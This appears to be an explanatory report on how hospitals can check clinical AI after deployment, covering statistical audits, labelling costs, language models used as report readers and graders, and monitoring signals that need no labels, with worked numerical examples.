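One test of the auditing program used a language model that reads clinical notes for information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use. Human reviewers had already labelled 81 notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. The auditing program started with no information about the categories but learned to concentrate on the weak ones, and it detected the problem with fewer labels than the other methods that started with none. In a separate simulation,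 an auditor who knew where the weakness was needed only 15 to 25 cases.

With so few checks, the test can show only whether the AI performs below a set standard for some group that makes up at least 5% of cases, which is less than most hospitals want to know. It can't estimate average performance, because the auditor deliberately looks for poor performance. Passing the test may also mean little, because auditors with a poor search strategy often passed a faulty model in the simulations. Zhou and colleagues warn against treating such a pass as proof that the model is sound.

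A hospital that wants an estimate can use the equivalent tool, a *confidence sequence*, which is a range that stays valid however often somebody looks at it. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) recommends such methods for systems whose correct answers arrive late. It also distinguishes harmful changes from harmless ones, so that the harmless ones don't trigger a costly investigation.

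### A proposal to make statistical testing standard

Dolin and colleagues propose replacing occasional manual checks of clinical AI with formal tests that have stated error rates. A hospital would first compare current patient data with data from before deployment. If the data have changed, it would test whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount, or below a fixed minimum. It would then look for the patients most affected and collect more labels for them.

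They also propose testing whether the pattern of right and wrong answers has changed. This test could raise an alarm if the head-CT tool became worse for elderly patients and better for young ones, even if its overall sensitivity stayed at 90%.

Comparing the incoming data needs no labels, but it can miss a change in what the same findings mean. Dolin and colleagues include a separate test for such changes, which requires labels even when the incoming data look normal.

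The tests assume that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution, but hospital data often violate this assumption. A patient with a brain bleed may have three scans in a week, and a tool that misses the bleed once will probably miss it again. If 69 scans with bleeds come from 23 patients, they contain much less information than scans from 69 separate patients would, and the usual formula will give too many false alarms. The hospital could use one scan per patient, but would need more patients.

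The case for stating error rates is strong, since a hospital otherwise can't know how often its checks will be wrong. The claim that the proposal saves labels is weaker, because the proposal is a position paper without a hospital trial, and testing performance still takes the numbers of labels calculated earlier. Dolin and colleagues expect savings from active labelling and from substitute labels that are easier to get, but they list label scarcity as an unsolved problem. They also leave out generative AI, so the proposal doesn't cover note-writing tools.

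### Cheaper people to supply the labels

A hospital could also make each label cheaper by asking non-specialists and combining their answers. This works badly for rare findings, because people who seldom see a positive case become less likely to report one. Epping, Caplin and colleagues call this the *prevalence effect* and cite evidence of it in radiology and airport baggage screening (*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, 2026).

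They first reanalysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as normal or as blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of leukaemia. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the students missed 51% of them. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the result slightly worse. If each person is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability:

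p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This is higher than *p* only if *p* is above one half. If each reader misses 60% of the blasts, the majority of three misses 65%.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete to label medical images. Two of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the app. Each contest paid $125 in total prizes, and participants had to label at least 200 images to qualify. Blasts made up 20% of the images that needed labels. The researchers mixed in images with known answers, which gave users feedback, and varied the share of blasts among these known images.

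When 20% of the feedback images were blasts and users answered yes or no, the combined verdict of nine people missed 28% of the blasts. Raising the share to 50% reduced the misses but increased the false alarms. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also reduced the misses. The best result at the 20% share came from correcting the probabilities with the formula:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

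Here *p* is the stated probability and *f* is the corrected one. The researchers estimated α and β from the images with known answers. When they corrected each person's answers before averaging them, the crowd still missed about 55% of the blasts. In one such dataset, about three-quarters of the images to which the crowd gave a probability between 29% and 43% were blasts, but all the images in that range counted as normal. When the researchers also corrected the crowd's average, misses fell to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%.

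The method still needs experts to supply the known answers, in this experiment for 232 images. The results also don't show that a crowd could check the head-CT tool, because the experiment used single small images of blood cells, while a head CT is a stack of images that takes training to read.

A radiologist who reads the 200 randomly chosen scans in the stratified design as a batch may stop expecting bleeds, because the batch usually contains none. As a precaution, the hospital could hide the AI's flags and shuffle all 485 scans together, so that about 20% show a bleed. It could also add old scans with known bleeds to measure how many the radiologist misses.

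### Keeping reviewers attentive when the AI is usually right

Labelling is quicker when an AI suggests the answer and a person only corrects it, but the person may then accept everything. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, show that paying for accuracy is a poor remedy. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *q* of its errors, the accuracy of the final answers is:

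1 − p × (1 − q)

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a careful reviewer can raise accuracy from 90% to 100%. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, even the most careful reviewer can add only one percentage point, so paying for each correct answer gives reviewers little reason to try. The payment has to rise tenfold to keep their effort the same. Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate payments based on accuracy alone also have to grow without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

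One proposal is to plant wrong suggestions in a random share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one they correct. In the simplest model of this scheme, the share of errors the reviewer catches equals the share of planted cases multiplied by the bonus. With 10% planted cases and a bonus of 8 units, the reviewer catches 80% of errors, however accurate the AI is. The expected bonus is 0.64 units per case. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, getting the same effort by paying for correct answers would cost about 80 units per case.

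In experiments, combining planted errors with active sampling cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. But the reviewers were simulated with equations that responded to payment exactly as the model assumes. Most hospital radiologists don't earn a fee for each label, and they have other reasons to be careful or to hurry.

Planted errors could still be useful without a bonus, because they measure how attentive the reviewers are. A hospital would have to keep them in a separate review queue, since a false finding in a live record could harm a patient. If reviewers find 40 of the AI's own errors in a batch and catch 80% of the planted ones, the AI probably made about 50. This estimate is only good if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, so the best errors to plant are the AI's past mistakes that someone has since corrected.

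## Can another AI do the checking?

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read a radiology report or grade a visit note in seconds. Hospitals can use one to check another AI in two ways. If people have already written down the correct answer, as radiologists do for head scans, the model can extract it from the report or the patient's chart. If the AI being checked writes text, the model can grade that text. Both methods produce *proxy labels*, which are inexpensive substitutes for human labels. They contain errors, and when a condition is rare, even a few errors can make a good tool look poor.

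### Extracting answers from reports

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*, built a report-reading system for a commercial head-bleed detector at 14 hospitals. It works in four steps:

1. The detector sends its result for each scan, bleed or no bleed, to a database.
2. Once a day, a script collects the radiologists' reports and isolates the impression, which is the report's short conclusion.
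3. Several language models receive the impression with instructions and examples, and each returns "true" or "false" for acute bleeding inside the skull.
4. A program combines their answers by vote and compares the outcome with the detector's result.

*Monitoring AI Performance After Deployment* (Maehara, 2025) describes a similar system for a lung-clot detector, with one small open-source model and a dashboard where staff can review individual cases. Radiology Partners, a large practice, already uses such monitoring routinely, extracting findings from reports to measure the PPV and sensitivity of its tools, according to Radiology Business' *How Radiology Partners is using large language models to monitor AI deployment*.

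Language models read clear reports well. In *Comparative performance of large language models in structuring head CT radiology reports* (2025), Takita, Walston and colleagues gave 3,949 Japanese reports to three models from 2024 and compared their answers with the consensus of two radiologists. The models found between 88% and 96% of the reported bleeds, and between 92% and 99% of their positive labels were right. Phrases such as "unchanged hemorrhage" led them to miss bleeds, and mentions of bleeding outside the skull led to false positives. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. Models can do just as well on reports about other body parts. In *Large Language Model-Based Uncertainty-Adjusted Label Extraction for Artificial Intelligence Model Development* (2025), 98.6% of the 61,488 labels that GPT-4o extracted from arm X-ray reports were correct.

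Charts are harder, because the answer may be spread across many notes or depend on judgement. A model can also be much less accurate on some kinds of information than on others, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues found in their audit.

Flanders and colleagues' results are less reassuring than Takita's. They calculated the detector's performance on the same 29,766 scans four times, each time using labels from a different combination of language models. The detector's apparent sensitivity ranged from 46% to 53% and its PPV from 59% to 74%. Dapamede (2024), in *Beyond FDA Clearance*, also used language-model labels to evaluate a commercial bleed detector and found a sensitivity of 92.2%, close to the 93.6% measured for its FDA clearance. The hospitals and methods differed, so the detectors may have performed differently, but label errors could explain part of the gap in sensitivity between the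 two studies.

### Why a few wrong labels matter so much

Suppose the hospital in the running example uses a report reader with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%. That is about what Takita and colleagues' figures imply for one of their three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Of the month's 2,000 head scans, 100 show a bleed, and the CT tool has its usual sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 95%. If the reader's errors are independent of the tool's, the average month looks like this:

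| Reader's label | Scans with a bleed | Scans without | Total | Flagged by the CT tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 95 | 38 | 133 | 87.4 |
| No bleed | 5 | 1,862 | 1,867 | 97.6 |

The reader labels 133 scans, or 6.65%, as bleeds, and 38 of those labels are wrong. The CT tool flags 90% of the 95 scans with real bleeds but only 5% of the 38 without one. It therefore flags 87.4 of the 133, so its sensitivity appears to be 66% instead of 90%. The PPV hardly changes (47% instead of 49%), because bleeds are common among flagged scans.

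The error also depends on how common bleeds are. If the hospital started scanning more people after minor falls and bleeds dropped from 5% of scans to 2%, the tool's apparent sensitivity would fall from 66% to 47%. A hospital that trusted the labels would conclude that the tool had gotten worse, even though neither the tool nor the reader had changed.

Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated this effect on 10,000 cases at a time. When 10% of patients had the condition, a reader that caught every case but had a specificity of 90% made a perfect tool appear 53% sensitive. (The abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but the results section and the arithmetic support 90%.) For very common conditions, a reader that misses cases makes the tool's specificity look too low instead. Chavoshi and colleagues therefore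 advise hospitals to write the reader's instructions to suit the condition. For a rare finding, the instructions should above all prevent false positives.

A more accurate reader helps a great deal. Takita and colleagues' figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of about 99.7%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the reader, the CT tool's apparent sensitivity would be about 85%.

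### Correcting for the reader's errors

If the hospital knows how often the reader errs, it can correct the share of scans labelled as bleeds. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out how that share arises:

labelled share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The *Rogan–Gladen correction* solves this equation for the true share:

true share = (labelled share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

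In the example, this gives (0.0665 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.0465 / 0.93, which is the correct 5%.

The correction works only if the reader is better than guessing, meaning that its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. The hospital also has to know both values for its own current reports. Figures from another hospital, or from before a change in how radiologists write, may be wrong. Chance can also push the corrected share below zero, which is impossible, as would happen if the reader labeled only 1.5% of scans as bleeds.

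To estimate the CT tool's sensitivity, the hospital can apply the formula separately to the flagged and unflagged scans. If the reader is equally accurate in both groups, this correctly gives 90 bleeds among the flagged scans and 10 among the others. But a small error in the reader's assumed specificity would change the second figure a lot, because the reader labels 2.51% of the unflagged scans as bleeds and the formula subtracts 2 percentage points of that as false positives. If the hospital assumed a specificity of 98% when it was really 97.5%, the formula would give about 20 missed bleeds instead of 10, and the tool's sensitivity would appear to be 82%.

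Estimating a specificity of 98% to within half a percentage point requires about 3,010 bleed-free reports that a person has also read. At half a minute per report, the reading takes about 25 hours.

It's usually less work to have people review the cases on which the reader and the tool disagree. In the example, rereading the roughly 143 such cases a month at half a minute each takes just over an hour. If the reviewer corrects all the reader's mistakes among them, the tool's estimated sensitivity is 91%, close to the true 90%.

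*Using a large language model for postdeployment monitoring*, a study abstract on the website of the vendor Aidoc, describes using a language model to read scan reports and compare them with the results of a lung-clot detector. The two disagreed on 373 of 11,999 scans (3.1%), and radiologists reviewed those. At five minutes per scan, reviewing the disagreements would take 31 hours, compared with 1,000 hours for all the scans. On 111 scans, only the detector had reported a clot. The system raised an alert for 29 of these because the radiologist had not engaged with the detector's finding, and four of the 29 turned out to be real clots.

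The abstract also reports that a fall of 2–3% in the detector's specificity would double or triple the number of disagreements, an increase the hospital could notice in about three weeks. A fall in sensitivity would be much harder to see, because only 10.7% of the scans showed a clot. Even a ten-point drop would raise the disagreement rate from 3.1% to about 4.2%.

### Grading notes and summaries

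AI-written text has no single correct answer to extract. A language model can instead compare the text with its source and score it, a method usually called *LLM-as-a-judge* (LLM stands for large language model). Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested it on summaries of patients' earlier visits, which other language models had written for a doctor about to see the patient. The procedure was:

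1. The researchers gave the grader the same material that physicians had used, namely the original notes, the summary, the specialty of the doctor it was for, and a guide for scoring nine qualities such as accuracy, thoroughness and organisation.
2. They added up to five examples that physicians had already scored.
3. The grader returned a score for each quality, mostly on a scale from 1 to 5.
4. The researchers ran it seven times and compared its median scores with those of seven physicians.

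On 40 test summaries, the best AI grader reached an *intraclass correlation* of 0.82 with the physicians, where 1 means perfect consistency between raters. In an earlier study, the physicians reached 0.87 with one another. The model graded each summary in 22 seconds for about 5 cents, while a physician needed about ten minutes. For 100 summaries, that is 37 minutes of computing compared with 17 hours of a physician's time. Grading each one seven times with the model would cost $35.

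The grader typically gave the same score as the physicians or one point more. These higher scores barely lower the study's version of the intraclass correlation, because it measures whether raters rank and space the summaries alike. A grader that scored every summary one point too high could still get a perfect correlation of 1. A hospital that wants to know whether its summaries are good enough, and not just whether they are getting worse, would have to correct for the higher scores.

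AI graders can agree closely with physicians on some tasks but not others. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a grader sorted AI answers to patients' questions about surgery into four categories and agreed with physicians on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.85. But *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison in which the best of five graders matched clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper advises checking a grader against physicians separately for each criterion, since a grader with high average agreement may still be unable to judge one of them.

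Omissions seem to be such a criterion. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight grader designs on AI-drafted visit notes. Each grader had the visit transcript and scored both a sound note and a copy with one flaw. The graders gave the flawed copy the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the flaw was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. When grading single notes, no design reliably flagged those with omissions more often than perfect ones. This is a serious weakness, because omissions were the most common kind of error that physicians reported in the Davis pilot.

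Graders do much better when they are told what to look for. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used a jury of ten language models to check whether particular facts appeared in clinical summaries, and compared the jury's answers with the majority verdict of seven physicians. The jury's agreement with that verdict (kappa) was 0.81 and a single physician's was 0.67, though the ranges around the two figures overlap. A hospital could use this method to look for omissions, but a clinician might then have to list the important facts of each visit, which is a large part of the work the grader was meant to save.

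### Combining many AI labels with a few human ones

A hospital doesn't have to choose between AI labels and human ones. *Prediction-powered inference* uses the AI's labels for all cases and a small human sample to correct their average error:

estimate = average AI label over all cases + average of (human label − AI label) in the sample

Suppose an AI grader flags a significant error in 14% of 10,000 AI-written notes. Clinicians review a random sample of 200 and find significant errors in 20 (10%), while the grader flagged 26 (13%). The grader's rate is three percentage points too high in the sample, so subtracting three points from 14% gives an estimate of 11% for all the notes.

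Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, this method doesn't require the hospital to know the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The estimate is right on average however biased the grader is, as long as the cases people label are chosen at random and their labels are correct. The grader's quality affects only how precise the estimate is.

The saving in human labels depends on how much the difference between human and AI labels varies, compared with the human labels themselves. If 10% of notes contain an error, a human label (1 for an error, 0 for none) has a variance of 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. The difference between the human and AI labels is 0 where they agree and 1 or −1 where they don't. If they disagree on 5% of notes, equally often in each direction, the difference has a variance of 0.05. The hospital then needs 0.05 / 0.09, or 56%, as many human labels for the same precision, a saving of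 44%. If they disagree on 1%, the saving is 89%.

The table applies this to measuring a 10% error rate to within three percentage points, assuming clinicians need 18 minutes per note, as they did in Shah and colleagues' study.

| Method | Human labels | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 384 | 115 |
| With a grader that disagrees on 10% of notes | 427 | 128 |
| With a grader that disagrees on 5% | 213 | 64 |
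| With a grader that disagrees on 1% | 43 | 13 |

These figures assume the grader has scored a very large number of notes. If it had scored only 2,000, the last two rows would need 264 and 53 human labels.

A poor grader makes the estimate less precise than one from human labels alone, as the 10% row shows. Giving the AI's labels less weight fixes this. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies each AI label in the formula by a number λ, which ranges from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full effect). With a well-chosen λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from human labels alone. In the example, the best λ for the grader that disagrees on 10% of notes is about 0.44, which turns the 11% loss into a saving of about 20%. For the grader that disagrees on 5%, the saving rises from 44% to 52%. The hospital has to estimate λ from its data, so the real savings would be slightly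 smaller.

Prediction-powered inference saves much less human labelling when errors are rare. The CT tool misses a bleed on 10 of 1,815 unflagged scans, or 0.55%, while the report reader mislabels about 2% of them. Even with the best λ, the method would save only about a fifth of the human labels. Using the reader to decide which scans a person should check works much better, since it labels about 46 of the unflagged scans positive, and nine or ten of those are real bleeds. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) similarly recommends using automatic scores first to organise a simple human sample, and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the extra work.

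### When the checker and the AI make the same mistakes

The calculation for the report reader was based on the assumption that its errors were unrelated to the CT tool's. If both make errors on the same scans, the tool looks better than it should. For example, old blood or changes after surgery might lead the tool to raise a false alarm and the radiologist to write an ambiguous report, which the reader then mislabels as a bleed. If half of the reader's 38 false labels fell on scans that the tool had wrongly flagged, the tool's apparent PPV would be 56% instead of the true 49%. Its apparent sensitivity would be 79%, which is closer to the truth than before, but only because two errors would partly cancel out.

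The detector's errors can also reach the language model through the radiologist's report. In Flanders and colleagues' study, radiologists could see the detector's result when they dictated their reports. If a wrong result swayed a radiologist, a language model that read the report perfectly would still pass the error on as a correct label. Language models are also poor at noticing that a report is wrong. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) found this when they tested the two models on radiology reports without giving them examples first.

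Shared mistakes are a greater danger when one language model grades another's writing. If speech recognition software transcribes "fifty milligrams" as "fifteen", both the transcript and the draft will contain the wrong dose, and a grader that compares them will find no error. A grader that misses the same kinds of error as the model it grades can even report an improvement when the notes have become worse. For example, an update to a note-writing tool might cut invented details from 11.5% of notes to 6% but raise omissions from 18% to 30%. A grader that can't detect omissions would record only the drop in invented details.

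The medical evidence so far doesn't show that models favour their own text when grading. Croxford and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored its own summaries lower than another grader did. Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, tested three leading models on four clinical tasks and found no systematic sign of favouritism, though a grader without this bias can still miss the same errors as the model that wrote the text.

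Adding more models helps less than their number suggests. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) notes that different language models often make highly correlated errors. A standard formula in survey statistics shows how much this matters. If *k* raters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their scores is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

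effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Voting among several models can't remove an error that most of them make. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, 32 models are worth about two independent raters, and even at 0.2 they are worth fewer than five. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) discusses this loss for panels of language models. Flanders and colleagues found that models often counted bleeding or swelling of the scalp as a bleed inside the skull, because the instructions specified the location only as "intracranial".

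Letting models discuss their scores doesn't reliably help either. In one of Croxford and colleagues' tests, a single grader gave a summary 3 out of 5 for organisation because one event was out of order. When two copies of the same model discussed the summary, both overlooked the problem and settled on 5.

Setting models against each other may work better. For *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues examined 565 notes from three commercial note-writing tools. Two AI models from different families tried to refute each of 5,898 suspected errors, and 618 survived. Clinicians then checked samples without knowing the AI's verdicts. The share of sampled notes with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard applied. A hospital would therefore have to define a failure before comparing figures from month to month.

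### When the checker changes

An update to the checker can look like a change in the AI it checks. Buckley and colleagues had three leading models score the same answers to diagnostic cases, using the same written criteria. On one set of cases, the average scores were 74% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 59% from GPT-5 and 57% from Claude Opus 4.6, while physicians gave 74%. A hospital that switched its grader from Gemini to GPT-5 would have seen its AI's score drop by 15 points, even if the AI's answers had stayed the same. The hospital couldn't fix this by adding a fixed correction, because the graders' relative strictness varied between sets of cases. Claude was also the harshest of the three on a second set but the most lenient on a third.

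The same can happen with report readers. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Gemini 1.5 Pro would lower the CT tool's apparent sensitivity from about 85% to 66%, given the error rates that Takita and colleagues' figures imply.

The best protection is to keep the checker's version fixed, which is easier if the hospital runs it on its own computers. Buckley and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, *PrecepTron*, on between 2 and 46 physician-scored cases per task. Training raised its agreement with physicians by 4 to 15 percentage points on all five tasks, and on three of them its agreement matched or exceeded the physicians' agreement with each other. The model needs only one graphics processor, so patient data can stay in the hospital. Showing the model five scored examples instead of training it was less dependable, and lowered agreement on one task from 76% to 67%.

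When the hospital eventually wants a newer checker, it can run the old and new versions on the same cases for a month and compare both with human labels. The correction used in prediction-powered inference also has to be measured again, by comparing the new version's labels with the human sample, because the old checker's correction doesn't apply to the new one. The existing human labels can be reused if the new version labels the same cases.

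### How much human checking remains

Researchers who use report readers still check some of the labels by hand. In *CT Ventricular Volume Reference Percentile Curves Using Automated nnU-Net Segmentation*, a language model screened 9,622 head-scan reports, and a doctor who couldn't see its answers read a random 471 of them (5%). Flanders and colleagues' two radiologists read 1,726 of 29,766 reports (6%), concentrating on disagreements. The study didn't measure the time saved, but at half a minute each, the roughly 28,000 reports they didn't read would have taken 234 hours. They found that 236 of the reports they read (14%) were too ambiguous or incomplete to show whether there was a bleed, so somebody would have to look at those scans.

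The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the number of cases, so checking a fixed percentage of them is a poor rule. If a clinician checks 60 randomly chosen AI labels and finds no mistake, the true error rate could still be 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 checks without a mistake. The 43 human labels in the earlier table are therefore too few to show that the grader is as good as the calculation assumes. About two-thirds of such samples would show no disagreement, and the hospital could easily think its estimate is more precise than it is. It could pool the samples over several months, provided the checker and the AI stayed the same.

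Staff who want to look at the results as they come in need a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary margin of error. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* proposes one that uses the AI's labels both to decide which cases people should check and to make the estimate more precise.

For the head-CT tool, someone could reasonably check the 143 reports each month on which the reader and the tool disagree, plus a random 200 on which they agree. This takes about three hours at half a minute per report. The random reports can reveal mistakes that the reader and the tool share, for example when the reader misinterprets a new phrase in the reports. Neither this check nor a language model that reads only reports can find a bleed that the radiologist didn't mention. That still takes blinded second readings of the scans.

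## What can be learned with no checked cases at all?

A hospital with no checked cases still has a record of everything its AI received and produced. It can check whether inputs are missing or late, whether inputs or outputs have changed, whether other AIs give the same answers, and how high the AI's confidence scores are. A computer can do this for every patient on the day the AI runs, and plot the results on a control chart. The hard part is working out what a change in these signals means for patients.

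### Missing and late inputs

A risk score calculated from a patient's record uses whatever the record contains at that moment. If a laboratory starts returning a blood test an hour later than before, the score may treat the result as absent and rate a sick patient as healthy. Counting missing inputs and timing late ones takes no medical knowledge. The Mayo team found its unrecognised troponin code with this kind of check.

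Kopanitsa examined whether missing and late data are associated with worse predictions. The four systems were in use for 18 to 24 months, and each made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds in that time. The table compares the systems' performance in pre-launch testing with their performance from the seventh month of use onward.

| System | What it predicts | Usual label lag | AUROC | Calibration slope |
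|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 24–72 hours | 0.82 → 0.78 | 1.01 → 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis within 6–12 hours | 3–14 days | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.99 → 0.69 |
| C | Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 2–8 weeks | 0.84 → 0.82 | 1.02 → 0.85 |
| D | Adverse outcome within 30 days, from CT or MRI scans | 7–30 days | 0.86 → 0.79 | 1.03 → 0.89 |

Calibration worsened in all four systems. A calibration slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. System A's slope of 0.71 means the real differences in risk between its patients were only about 71% as large as predicted, measured in log odds. In the first six months, its slope had already fallen to 0.88, while its AUROC had fallen only slightly, to 0.81. System D's AUROC fell the most, although its calibration worsened less than the others'.

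Calibration tended to be worse in months when more inputs were missing. In System A, a rise of one standard deviation in missing data went with a fall of 0.42 standard deviations in the calibration slope, a standardised coefficient of −0.42. The coefficient was −0.38 in System B, −0.24 in C and −0.21 in D. For late data, the coefficients for Systems A to D were −0.35, −0.27, −0.08 and −0.23, though the one for System C could be chance. Changes in patient demographics had almost no link to the slope in any system. In Systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes.

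These problems appeared before or alongside the decline in calibration. The computer recorded them at the time of each prediction, while System C's labels took weeks to arrive. Kopanitsa therefore recommends using such signals as an early warning and outcomes to confirm the warning.

The evidence comes from one organisation's systems, which Kopanitsa anonymised, so outsiders can't investigate what went wrong. The analysis shows only associations, and something else, such as busier wards, may have caused both the missing data and the poor calibration. Each system also supplied at most 24 data points, one a month. Staff saw the predictions, so label contamination may have made the systems look worse than they were. Kopanitsa mentions this but did not adjust for it. A hospital can still repair a late data feed before it knows whether missing data causes poor calibration.

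### Changes in inputs and outputs

An AI that reads images rarely has missing inputs, but the images can change. The usual way to detect this is to compare recent images with a batch from a period when the AI worked well. A neural network reduces each image to a short list of numbers, and a program measures the distance between the two batches. The program then pools all the images, splits them at random into two new batches and measures again, repeating this 999 times. If hardly any random split gives a distance as large as the original one, the images have probably changed. The program can compare the AI's outputs in the same way.

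Five radiology societies suggest in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that hospitals could record the characteristics of their images when they accept an AI, and re-evaluate the AI if those characteristics change. But published tests suggest that a change in the images often doesn't make the AI worse.

*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* covers 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group near Toronto, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A detector that combined the images with the AI's outputs detected the first wave after some delay, but the AI's average AUROC across 14 findings hardly changed. An average can hide a decline for one finding, and in later experiments, scores for single findings changed more than the averages did.

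Detection also took many images. When the researchers simulated a shift by adding male patients, they detected a 40% increase with batches of 4,000 images but detected nothing with batches of 500. A small hospital could need months to collect 4,000 images. A 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 was enough to raise an alarm, but for patients aged 65 or over it took a 30% increase, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

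In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether such alarms indicate harm. They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as adding blur or noise, and gave the altered images to two AIs. One monitor tracked the numbers inside each AI that summarise the image, and another tracked the AI's outputs. The first raised an alarm in 97% of tests and the second in 52%.

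Badea and colleagues then made six harmless changes to the AI's internal numbers. The AI's last step is a weighted sum of these numbers, so the researchers could raise some and lower others without altering the answer. The internal monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did.

The best warning sign also depended on the kind of harm. A shift in the AI's average predicted risk best predicted how much the *Brier score* would worsen. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none). Estimates based on the shift had less than half the error of simply assuming the average harm from other kinds of alteration. For the loss of AUROC, however, estimates based on the shift had 63% more error than that simple assumption, and the internal numbers gave the best estimates.

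Both AIs were mediocre, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, and the alterations were artificial. However, two better AIs gave the same result for the harmless changes. An alarm about inputs is still useful because it can prompt a hospital to check some cases after an unannounced scanner upgrade instead of waiting for the next review. But a hospital that withdrew its AI at every alarm would often lose a working tool.

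### Disagreement between AIs

If two AIs read the same scan and give opposite answers, at least one of them is wrong. A hospital can use such disagreements to look for errors without knowing the correct answer. Similarly, it can use a language model to check another AI's text.

Venugopal and colleagues proposed an early version, called *predictive divergence*, in 2023. They ran three commercial AIs on 3,993 chest X-rays from one clinic to look for consolidation, meaning lung tissue filled with fluid or other material. For each period, they compared the distributions of the AIs' scores using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical:

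divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

Here *P* and *Q* are the two AIs' distributions, *M* is the average of the two, and KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log(P / M) over all possible scores.

The divergence between the first and second AI rose from 0.12 in late 2019 to 0.27 in June 2020, after COVID-19 had arrived. The divergence between the first and third fell from 0.55 to 0.17. The researchers suspect that the third AI had been reporting consolidation too readily, and that the pandemic made consolidation common enough for its answers to look normal. If so, the scores of the first and third AIs became more similar even though neither AI had improved. The study used no correct answers, so it can't show which AI was right. The measure also compares whole batches of scores, so two AIs could have a divergence of zero while flagging entirely different patients.

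A later system compares the answers scan by scan. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, describe the Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM), which checks a head-bleed detector in three steps:

1. Five neural networks, each trained separately to find bleeds, read the same scan as the detector.
2. A program counts how many of the five agree with the detector.
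3. Depending on the count, the radiologist sees a suggestion to have more, the same or less confidence in the detector's answer than usual.

EMM needs only the detector's yes or no, so it works with commercial products whose scores and inner workings are hidden. The team tested it with an FDA-cleared detector on 2,919 scans, 45% of which showed a bleed. When all five networks agreed with the detector, the detector was right on 1,479 of 1,617 scans (91%). When at least one disagreed, it was right on 848 of 1,302 (65%).

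Disagreement was therefore a real warning sign, but on 138 scans the detector and all five networks were wrong together. The published totals imply that 117 of these were missed bleeds, more than a fifth of the 532 that the detector missed. These were the cases where a radiologist most needed a warning, and EMM would have indicated extra confidence in the wrong answer. Most of the shared errors involved very faint bleeds or harmless features that closely resembled bleeds.

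EMM can also raise a false alarm by casting doubt on a correct answer. Fang and colleagues calculated how often this would happen at different prevalences. For a hospital with 2,000 scans, 5% of them showing a bleed, their figures imply roughly the following:

| Detector's answer | Wrong answers | Wrong answers that EMM points out | False alarms from EMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 71 | 23 | 3 |
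| No bleed | 40 | 8 | 28 |

EMM is clearly useful for scans on which the detector reports a bleed. For scans on which it reports none, Fang and colleagues found a net benefit only when 30% of scans showed a bleed. At 5%, false alarms affected 1.4% of scans, while accuracy improved by only 0.41%. In their policy brief for Stanford HAI, the team also warns that false alarms often outweigh the gains when bleeds are rare.

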